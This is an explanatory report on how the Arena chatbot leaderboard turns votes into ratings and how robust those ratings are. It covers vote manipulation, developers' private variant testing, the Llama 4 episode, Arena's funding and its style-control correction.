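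The shift moves every rating by the same amount, so that one chosen model gets a fixed score. Huang and colleagues report that Arena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. Only differences between ratings matter, and in terms of ratings (R) the first formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came tenth with 1,501. With a 26-point lead, Gemini should win about 54% of votes between the two models if nobody votes for a tie, since 1/(1 + 10^(−26/400)) is about 0.54.

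The last column below shows roughly how many direct comparisons it would take to tell each lead from a coin toss.

| Opponent of the first-placed model | Rating | Lead | Expected share for first place | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (second) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% | 9,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (tenth) | 1,501 | 26 | 54% | 700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% | 60 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% | 12 |

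The figure of 700 comes from the usual 5% standard for significance. With n votes between equal models, each model's share has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. That is 1.9 points for 700 votes, so a share of 54% is about two standard errors from 50%. With 700 votes, a real 26-point rating lead would pass the test only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,400 votes. Arena can manage with fewer direct battles because votes against other models also help determine each rating.

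DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena lists at about a hundredth of the price, should still win 37% of its battles against the top model. Someone who wants help with everyday emails may reasonably care more about the price. (The published ratings include style control, a correction for length and formatting, so actual vote shares can differ somewhat from these.)

### Sampling, reweighting and error bars

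According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least a fifth of battles are between two public models. The rest can include private variants, unreleased versions that appear under code names. Public models typically have an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the ranking.

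Models still end up with very different numbers of votes. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this would only make some ratings noisier than others. In practice, a model can do better against certain opponents than the ratings predict, so its own rating depends on how often it meets them. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of that kind appear, so that common match-ups don't dominate. Arena says this makes the ratings unbiased however it samples the models. That seems right for the mix of opponents, but the weights can't correct for changes in Arena's users and their questions since 2023. Arena acknowledges in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that the weights also make the ratings noisier.

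Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each rating. For a model facing equally strong opponents, the interval would be about 22 points either way after 1,000 votes and about 7 points after 10,000. In Arena's example of how noisy ratings are with few votes, the same model was submitted twice and scored 1,069 and 1,054, with intervals of around 20 to 27 points either way. Arena used to calculate the intervals by bootstrapping, or redrawing the votes at random many times and refitting the ratings each time. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same answer with much less computing.

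Arena uses the intervals to work out a best and a worst possible rank for each model. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval is above this model's interval. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval. Arena calls two models tied if their ranges of possible ranks overlap.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces Arena's public ranking code, includes figures that show this. In votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. No other model's interval reached 1,118, so it was alone in first place. Grok 4 was third, with an interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval was entirely above that range, so Grok 4's best possible rank was second. Seven of the other nine models in the top ten had intervals that extended above 1,078, so its worst possible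 rank among the ten was eighth.

Arena's rule that two models tie when their intervals overlap is cautious. If each interval extends 6 points either way, the scores must be 12 points apart for the models to rank separately, although a difference of about 8.5 points would already be significant if their errors are independent. A tie therefore doesn't show that two models are equally good. The intervals also account only for chance variation in which votes came in, not for whether other people would vote the same way.

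### Harder prompts

Many prompts on Arena are too easy to show much difference between good models, so Arena also publishes rankings for harder subsets. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) listed seven criteria, including whether a prompt asks for a specific output, needs knowledge of a field or involves several levels of reasoning. The language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct checked more than a million prompts against these criteria. Llama's output only determines which battles are included, and users' votes still decide the ranking.

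By November 2025 about a third of all prompts counted as hard, and Arena added a stricter subset, Arena Expert, which selects 5.5% of prompts for their depth of reasoning and specificity. In December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' ratings on expert and general prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 on general prompts and 1,545 on expert ones, while Grok 4.1 scored 1,465 and 1,440. At those ratings, Claude would win about 65% of expert battles against Grok but slightly under half of general ones. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9.

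With only 5.5% of the votes, the intervals are about four times as wide, so the gaps must be larger to be equally strong evidence. Arena also selects the prompts by their content, which doesn't guarantee that the voter is an expert. Someone can paste in a graduate-level chemistry question and vote for a wrong answer that sounds more confident. The larger gaps are encouraging, but they would be more convincing if specialists had checked some of the votes.

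### Battles inside ordinary chats

Arena also lets people chat with a model of their choice. In early 2026 it began an experiment that occasionally inserts a battle into such a chat, and the user returns to the chat after voting. From March, Arena converted 10% of these sessions to battles between two models drawn at random, and on 12 May it began counting the votes towards its rankings.

These battles begin partway through a conversation. According to Arena, their requests are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. They are closer to how people use a chat model than a visitor's one-off test question is. Arena discards the battle if the user skips the vote, so all the new votes are for one answer or the other.

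Users' votes were also biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. The left-side bias should mostly average out if Arena assigns sides at random, but the company bias would still help companies whose models people already like to chat with. After talking to Claude, a user may prefer another Claude model's answer because it feels familiar, or because it fits better with what came before.

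Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + β × direct + γ × same

Here A is the model on the left, and "direct" is 1 for a battle inside an ordinary chat and 0 otherwise. "Same" is 1 if A comes from the same company as the earlier answers, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither or both do. The program estimates β and γ together with the strengths. If β were 0.1, for example, the left-hand model would win 52.5% of battles between equally strong models, and the program would attribute the extra 2.5 points to its position. The correction applies one average effect to all companies, so a company with unusually loyal users could keep part of its advantage.

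### Whose preferences count?

Anyone can vote on Arena, and nobody balances the voters to match a wider population. The FAQ describes them as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, though the mix leans towards software developers.

The mix of voters can decide which model ranks first. Suppose 60% of people under 40 prefer model A and 60% of older people prefer model B. If four-fifths of a site's voters are under 40, A wins 56% of the votes. In a population where two-fifths are under 40, A would win only 48%. Collecting another million votes from the same site would make the 56% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't correct for the difference in age.

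Evaluators can deal with this by recruiting a panel and recording each voter's demographics. Prolific, a company that finds participants for research, does this in its HUMAINE project, which *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the resulting data has 174,000 votes on 33 models, with each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. Analysts can use such data to rank the models separately for each group, or to weight the groups by their share of the population.

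Ranking models separately for each group takes a lot of votes. For 15 of the models, the same paper reports 2,998 votes from Republicans and 3,594 from supporters of the British Labour Party. The smallest ethnic group it lists cast 1,392. That is about 190 votes per model, which gives an interval of roughly 50 points either way, or twice the present gap between first and tenth place on Arena. HUMAINE can show large differences between such groups, but it gives little evidence of which of two similar models a small group prefers.

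The paper also splits votes from Arena itself into groups and finds that two groups often disagree about which of two models is better. Some of these reversals will be due to chance, especially where the models are close. The paper argues that this disagreement is a reason to move from a single ranking to maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory that can choose a mix of candidates when none beats all the others.

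Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, sorts voters in its SEAL Showdown ranking by profession. It took the most recent job title from each user's CV and had a language model assign it to one of 12 categories. It also analysed 108,176 battle prompts and more than half a million other requests, and found that professions use chat models differently. A law firm could learn more from lawyers' votes than from Arena's overall ranking, although lawyers who have given Scale a CV aren't a random sample of lawyers. PRISM, an academic dataset from 2024, covers more countries. It links ratings of chat models by 1,500 people from 75 countries to their survey answers about their background and values.

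A panel and Arena usually differ in their prompts, dates and instructions as well as their voters, so any of these could explain why they disagree about a model. Showing both groups the same pairs of answers would better isolate the effect of the voters. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) cites research on other kinds of text in which paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated generated text very differently from schoolteachers, which suggests that the choice of raters matters. The paper also notes that organisers who recruit voters know who is voting, but that people who chat because they were asked to may behave less like ordinary users.

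### How few votes can change first place

Arena has released 57,477 votes on 64 older models. Huang and colleagues found that removing just two of these votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the original runner-up had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Upsets like these strongly affect ratings. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote pulls on a rating in proportion to the gap between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. If a chat model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its rating up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one surprising loss cancels 19 expected wins. The loss might come from a careless click, or the weaker model might have given the better answer.

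Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried reversing votes, and found that reversing three changed the top model in the same data. Their method needed five removals to change the top model, while Huang and colleagues needed two. The numbers differ because both methods search by approximation and may miss a smaller set of votes, so the true minimum is at most the number each method found.

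| Data | Comparisons | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 17 | 15 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

The basketball figures suggest that any ranking is easy to overturn when the top two are nearly level, so the problem isn't peculiar to chat models or careless voters. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's much firmer ranking to its expert judges and carefully written questions. Those may have helped, but MT-Bench also had only six models, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the rest.

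These are also worst cases, in which someone with all the votes picks out the most influential ones. Although the top of the ranking was fragile, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that 30 random changes hardly affected the overall order of the 64 models. Even reversing 30 carefully chosen votes swapped only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, giving a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.985.

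Confidence intervals also help show how firm a ranking is. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that moving a lower model above its neighbour with no overlap between their intervals took about 13 times as many changes as simply swapping them, averaged over several datasets. On Arena, reversing one vote was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 12 to swap them without overlap. The tests covered lower positions in the rankings, so the figure doesn't apply directly to first place. Huang and colleagues found that even when a ranking took intervals into account, a model could lose its position as sole leader after a few votes were removed.

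The present ranking has about 160 times as many votes as the released set. This makes its top places firmer, but by less than you would expect from the total, because firmness depends mostly on the number of votes involving those models, and the newest models have had the least time to collect them. The 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026 is worth about one percentage point in win rate. If the second model had 10,000 votes, turning about 100 of its losses into wins would close the gap, or about 50 if they were all losses to the leader. Random noise probably wouldn't often favour one side by that much, but an organised group could.

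### Careless votes

People use Arena largely because it gives free access to many models, and they can vote without reading both answers. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in Arena's released data with random ones and tracked the rankings of three models. One rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. The share of careless votes on Arena is unknown.

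This is consistent with the finding that random changes barely matter, because that finding involved 30 votes, while 10% of the data is more than 5,000. On average, random votes bring ratings closer together. A model that wins 60% of careful votes wins 59% when a tenth of the votes are random. That alone wouldn't reverse the order of two models that face similar opponents. Zhao and colleagues' models moved in opposite directions, which looks more like noise among models with similar ratings in the middle of the table. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles.

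Careless votes are hard to spot one at a time, because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to rate the reasoning, writing style and other qualities of answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students agreed very little, with a kappa of at most 0.27. Comparing whole voting records works better, because people who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which models are good overall.

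### Dishonest votes and the defences

Voters can also cheat. Arena hides the models' names, but models have recognisable habits of wording, and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* reports that a simple program could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline copy of Arena without defences, roughly a thousand dishonest votes moved a leading model by a place or so. A cheat would have to submit many more prompts than votes, because the chosen model rarely comes up. Moving the fifth-placed model to the top took about 3,100 votes and 206,000 prompts. The researchers worked with Arena's developers, who said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

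Most of the defences make cheating harder. Arena already had bot checks and limits on how often people can vote, and it was adding logins and stronger CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to block bots. Bot checks alone aren't enough, since Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past them in October 2024, all cast as ties to avoid distorting the ranking. Logins make it harder to run many accounts, but they may also discourage honest users or change what people are willing to ask.

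Arena also filters the votes afterwards. Since July 2025 it has capped the number of battles it keeps for each very common prompt, which removes about 10% of votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the user tries to get a model to reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%.

In September 2025 Arena added a filter for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, saying that they voted arbitrarily rather than on the quality of the answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* had proposed a test for such users. The test calculates how likely a user's whole series of votes would be if the user shared ordinary voters' preferences, then compares that likelihood with those of simulated honest users. It flags a user as suspicious if their votes are less likely than 99% of the simulated records.

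A careful cheat can get around such a test by voting in line with the public ranking in every battle that doesn't involve the model they are targeting. Arena could counter this by publishing slightly altered ratings and looking for voters who follow them, but changes large enough to catch cheats would also put models in the wrong order for everyone else. The researchers conclude that the defences can make manipulation much more expensive but can't rule it out, since someone with enough money could hire real people to vote.

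The test also assumes that honest voters have similar preferences. Someone who writes in a less common language, or who dislikes the long answers that most voters reward, could look anomalous even when voting honestly. A stricter filter is more likely to remove the minority preferences that recruited panels try to capture.

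## How have developers gained rank without a better model?

A developer can climb Arena's ranking without dishonest votes. It can enter a version of its model tuned to please Arena's voters and release a different one, as Meta did with Llama 4 in April 2025. It can also test many variants privately and release whichever scores best. In late April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that Meta, Google and a few other large developers were benefiting from such testing. The dispute that followed led Arena to change some of its rules.

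### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone can download, in early April 2025. Its announcement gave an Arena rating of 1,417, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rating belonged to "an experimental chat version", not the model people could download. The programmer Simon Willison first attributed it to the released model in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction.

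On 8 April Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than other models', with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

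Many models between second and 32nd place had nearly equal scores, so the fall was smaller than the ranks suggest. The experimental version's layout explains only part of its success, because it still came fifth with style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting.

A Meta spokesperson, quoted by AI News, called it "a chat optimized version we experimented with" that also did well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the mixed reports about the released models to services that were still setting them up, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

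The votes were probably sound, and Arena's users did like the experimental version. The mistake was to treat its rating as evidence about another model. Arena's rules already limited the public ranking to models that outsiders could use (LMSYS, 2024), but they did not require developers to confirm that the tested and released versions were the same.

### Counting the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* looked at how often developers test private variants. Its first author and several co-authors worked for Cohere, whose latest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time, according to The Logic. Others were at universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The paper discloses that Cohere competes on Arena. It traces the study to late 2024, when Cohere researchers thought one of their models was appearing in too few battles. They asked Arena about it and learned that some developers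 were testing several variants at once.

The study covers 243 public models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and draws on about 2 million battles. Private variants don't appear in the data that Arena releases, so the researchers wrote a program to look for them on the site, which collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. The program first asked the two models who they were, which makes Arena discard the vote. It then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. If a code-named model consistently named the same company as its maker, the researchers attributed the model to that company.

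The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main text ranking. Meta had another 16 on the ranking for questions about images. They found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate, because a model can name the wrong company as its developer and 14 variants couldn't be matched to any company. Meta's total may also be unusually high because the three months studied came just before the Llama 4 release. But private testing was clearly routine. LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

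The researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they showed only that Meta could have released the highest scorer of 27, not that it did. They also point to a week in November 2024 when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and a newer Google model on the 21st. Google is unlikely to have developed a new leading model in a week, so it had probably been testing several at once, but this evidence is indirect.

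### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,400. Each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly right after 1,200 votes. The highest of the ten measured ratings will be about 1,415 on average. If the developer releases that variant, its rating will be about 15 points too high, even though every vote was honest. Choosing the best of many versions on a fixed test has the same effect.

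The table shows the expected inflation for equal variants with independent, normally distributed errors.

| Variants tested | 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Each additional variant tested adds less to the inflation than the one before, and more votes per variant reduce it. When M and n are large, the inflation is roughly proportional to √(log M / n), where M is the number of variants and n is the number of votes each receives.

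*The Leaderboard Illusion* proves that reporting only the best of several variants' scores inflates the expected score, however the errors are distributed. If F(x) is the chance that one variant scores below x, the chance that all N variants do so is F(x)ᴺ, which is smaller unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best score is therefore more likely than a single score to reach x, and it is higher on average.

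Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer also tends to pick a model that Arena's voters like better than the average variant. Suppose the ten variants' true ratings vary too, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the highest will be about 22 points above the average. About half of that lead is real and half is luck, so the rating overstates how much better the model is.

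The paper's simulation mixes these two effects. It gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although the paper's summary of findings puts it at about 100 points from only 10. Both numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary, so neither measures what happens on Arena. A second simulation makes a sounder point about fairness. A developer with slightly weaker models can outrank one with stronger models by testing several variants while the other submits only one.

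### Two trials on Arena

The researchers also tried this on Arena in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052 (1,054 in Arena's account, mentioned earlier), with four other models ranked between them. With intervals of about plus or minus 20 points, chance alone would put two copies about 12 points apart on average. A 17-point gap is therefore unremarkable, but a developer who could keep the better score would still have gained four places.

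They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been strong candidates for release, and each was slightly better on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, so Arena's voters probably preferred one version. The advantage can therefore arise with only two entries, though two pairs of models are too few to show how large it usually is.

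### Arena's reply

Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. This rule stops developers from advertising the score of a model they never release. But as Willison objected, developers can see all their private scores before deciding which model to release, and that choice can still inflate the published score.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. In Arena's simulation, which started from real Arena data, 50 tests with 3,000 votes inflated the score by about 11 points. This is close to the 14 points in the table above, so the two sides largely agree about the luck involved. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, correctly says that the paper's larger figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores vary. Arena calls the remaining boost minimal.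 That is fair when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but 11 points is more than the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

Arena also says that the bias soon disappears because new users keep voting after the release. If a rating counts all votes equally, the inflation is proportional to the share of votes cast before the release. Arena's 11 points would fall to about 7 after 2,000 new votes, and to between 2 and 3 after 10,000. The argument is correct in the long run, but most of the publicity comes in the first few days, when the inflation is largest. Arena could remove the inflation immediately by excluding the votes cast before the release.

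Arena welcomes the other part of the gain, which comes from real differences between variants. It replied that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a reasonable defence if Arena's voters want what other users want. Otherwise, developers are selecting models for the tastes of one site's voters. The experience of Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, illustrates the problem, though he is only one user. The Decoder reported that he became suspicious after a Gemini model ranked far above the rest but seemed worse in everyday use than Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower.

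Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who selects the best of several scores is exploiting that noise.

Arena denied that its policy was secret, noting that it had published rules for private testing in March 2024. Those rules let a developer test an unreleased model anonymously, receive the result privately and withdraw the model. They include nothing about testing several variants at once, and Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that everyone may do so.

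Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer can submit as many variants as Arena has capacity for, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The researchers ran some of those nine tests as an experiment after learning that such tests were possible. Cohere's tests show that a company could get access by asking, but not that smaller developers knew they could ask.

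### Who gets the conversations

Developers also get data from battles, because they can keep any user prompt that Arena sends to their own servers. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20% of its battles. Developers can collect more prompts by testing more private variants. In the Cohere experiment, the share of prompts collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

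*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, which was 68 times the share of leading academic and non-profit labs. Arena objected that the paper put open models at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about whether "open" includes models whose developers release only the weights. The revised paper gives 29.7% for those models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%.

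Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. The researchers found that one model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Each figure is the highest of many daily rates, estimated from roughly 150 battles a day, so both probably overstate the usual rates, especially for companies with many models. Even so, the gap is too large to be only chance.

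Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, and said it does this to improve users' experience. Under the rules LMArena (2025) published in May, a model in the top ten had three times the sampling weight of an ordinary one, and a new model had five times the weight until it reached 3,000 votes. Visitors presumably prefer good answers, but the policy also gives the most data to developers who are already ahead.

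It is less certain that the extra data raises a model's rating. The paper's main evidence is the training experiment described earlier, in which a small model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that an LLM judge decided those wins, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. The improvement would have been worth about 200 rating points if human voters had agreed with the judge, but nobody tested that. Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, according to the paper. Some real gain is therefore likely, although a correlation across ordinary models may weaken when developers train for the test. The paper also has no direct evidence of how much the large developers train on their Arena data, though Arena says it shares conversations with them to help them improve their models.

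### Models that disappear from battles

The paper's last finding is that many models stop appearing in Arena's battles. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 public models had almost no new battles. The researchers call these 205 "silently deprecated", but not all the removals were silent. At least nine models must be in both groups, since 47 and 205 add up to more than 243. Arena had removed about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models, a fairly modest difference.

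Removing old models can distort ratings when users' questions change, even though removal is sensible in itself. The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second, and the battles shifted from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. When D was removed halfway through, its rating reflected only the early battles, in which it had looked weak, and the four models finished in a completely different order than when D stayed. Something similar could happen to a model that is good at Russian if Arena retired it before Russian prompts became common.

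Removing models can also break the chain of comparisons that the Bradley–Terry model relies on. If no model in one group has ever met a model in another, the votes can't determine how the groups compare. If the groups have met but one won every battle, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. In a simulation with seven models and few links between them, the method put four in the wrong order. The research shows that this could happen on Arena, but not that it has. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to rare match-ups, which makes the mix of opponents fairer but can't supply new votes for a retired model.

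### What Arena changed

Sara Hooker, a senior author of the paper and then head of Cohere's research lab, told BetaKit, "We want changes to the arena." Arena has clearly adopted one of the paper's five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score, with no retractions | Not adopted. Only the developer sees private results |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several if Arena has capacity |
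| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or both worse and dearer than others |
| Give more battles to pairs whose results are still uncertain | Partly. Public models usually have an equal chance, with adjustments |
| List all removed models | Adopted. Arena has kept a public list since June 2025 |

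Arena also made changes that the paper hadn't asked for. In May 2025 it said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release, however few the variants. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the policy doesn't give a number.

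The tag makes readers aware of the inflation but doesn't remove it. If ten equally good variants each received 1,000 votes, the minimum for joining the ranking, the highest-rated one would come out about 17 points too high. The tag also doesn't show whether the developer tested two variants or 50, which greatly affects how much readers should discount the rating.

The rules now deal more directly with what Meta did. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets a developer publish a rating shortly before the model's general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and must make the model publicly available within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can run the test again. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference, but a false written statement would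 be harder to excuse than an ambiguous announcement.

Once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, the developer can no longer stop the test or keep the score off the ranking. Developers can still withdraw unreleased models without the public seeing a score, although ending that practice was the paper's main recommendation.

### Income from the companies it ranks

In 2024 Arena, then a university project, said it was funded by gifts with "no strings attached". It has since become a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, through a service called AI Evaluations that it launched in September 2025. By January 2026, customers were using the service at an annual rate of more than $30 million (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion that month, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*.

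By the end of June, Arena's income had passed a rate of $100 million a year. Customers pay for what they use, so this income isn't guaranteed to continue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). That could make Arena more anxious to keep its largest customers happy.

Some developers pay Arena, which raises the concern that it might favor them. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, tells users that their votes help sustain "a free and independent platform" and says that Arena evaluates models "transparently and openly". TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* reports that the founders also stress the "structural neutrality" of their method. Users decide which model wins each battle, and Arena has published the code that turns votes into ratings.

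This is a decent answer to the fear that Arena would secretly raise a customer's rating, if outsiders can get the votes and repeat the calculation. In May 2025 Arena promised that from July it would publish all the votes behind its public ranking. In its current policy, Arena promises only to share some of its data periodically, though it still says anyone can audit the ranking with what it releases. Neither *The Leaderboard Illusion* nor the reports on Arena's revenue give evidence that a payment has changed a rating.

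The answer is weaker for the rules around the ranking. Arena decides how many private variants a developer may test, who gets conversation data and whether the public sees unsuccessful results. AI Evaluations also gives its customers samples of users' feedback, so developers who can pay get more data than those who can't. Publishing every private score would make the ranking easier to trust, but it would also expose the failures of companies that Arena now depends on for income.

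## Do voters reward style and flattery, and can a score correct for it?

Voters favour long answers and, to a lesser extent, cheerful and neatly formatted ones. Arena estimates the average effect of length and formatting and removes it from the ratings. This correction works reasonably well for ordinary chat but does little about flattery, which is harder to measure and can do harm.

### How much style sways votes

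Length has the largest measured effect. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analyses votes from comparisons that appear during users' ordinary chats. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. With such a large difference in length, the longer answer probably also says more, so these figures overstate the appeal of length alone.

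Voters also respond to tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", which ask for a harsh answer.

These win rates don't separate the effect of tone from other differences between models. Newer models had become more expressive, and they were probably better in other ways too. When LMArena estimated the effects of tone, length, layout and model strength together, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis made almost no difference, which suggests that emojis don't explain the votes for Meta's experimental Llama 4.

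### Style control

Arena's correction adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it in August 2024:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(θ_A − θ_B + g × s)

The sigmoid is the function 1/(1 + e^−x) from the original formula, and θ is again a model's strength. In the new term, the style difference s is how much more of some feature A's answer has than B's, and g is the weight voters give that feature on average. LMSYS used four features, each with its own weight: length, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

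For length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens is trivial between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) but large between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). LMSYS then puts all the features on a common scale so that their weights are comparable.

The program estimates the weights and the models' strengths together. Suppose models A and B compete in 1,000 battles, and A wins 60% of those in which its answer is longer by a certain amount but only 50% of those in which it is shorter by the same amount. The program treats the difference as an effect of length and bases A's strength on its predicted win rate for answers of equal length, which is about 55%.

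Suppose models A and B are equally skilled, but A's wordier style is worth 0.25 on this scale. A will win 56% of the votes, since sigmoid(0.25) is 0.56. Without the extra term, the program would rate A about 43 points higher than B (0.25 × 400/ln 10), which is more than the 26 points between first and tenth place in November 2026. With the term, both models get the same rating. If A won only 53% of the votes, its rating would be about 23 points below B's, because an equally skilled model with A's style should have won 56%.

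The figure of 0.25 is realistic because LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length. The weights for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. Layout seemed to matter more when LMSYS left length out, and the weight for lists was then 0.111. But long answers also tend to contain more lists.

The correction changed some ranks considerably:

| Model, August 2024 | No correction | Length only | Layout only | Both |
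|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS was responding to complaints that GPT-4o mini ranked too high and Claude too low, and the correction moved both in the expected direction. The complaints were anecdotal, so this shift is weak evidence that the new order is right.

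### The same idea with an LLM judge

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had already applied this kind of correction to an LLM judge. AlpacaEval had 805 instructions and used GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the baseline, the model that every other model was compared with.

Their regression has three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(skill difference + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term)

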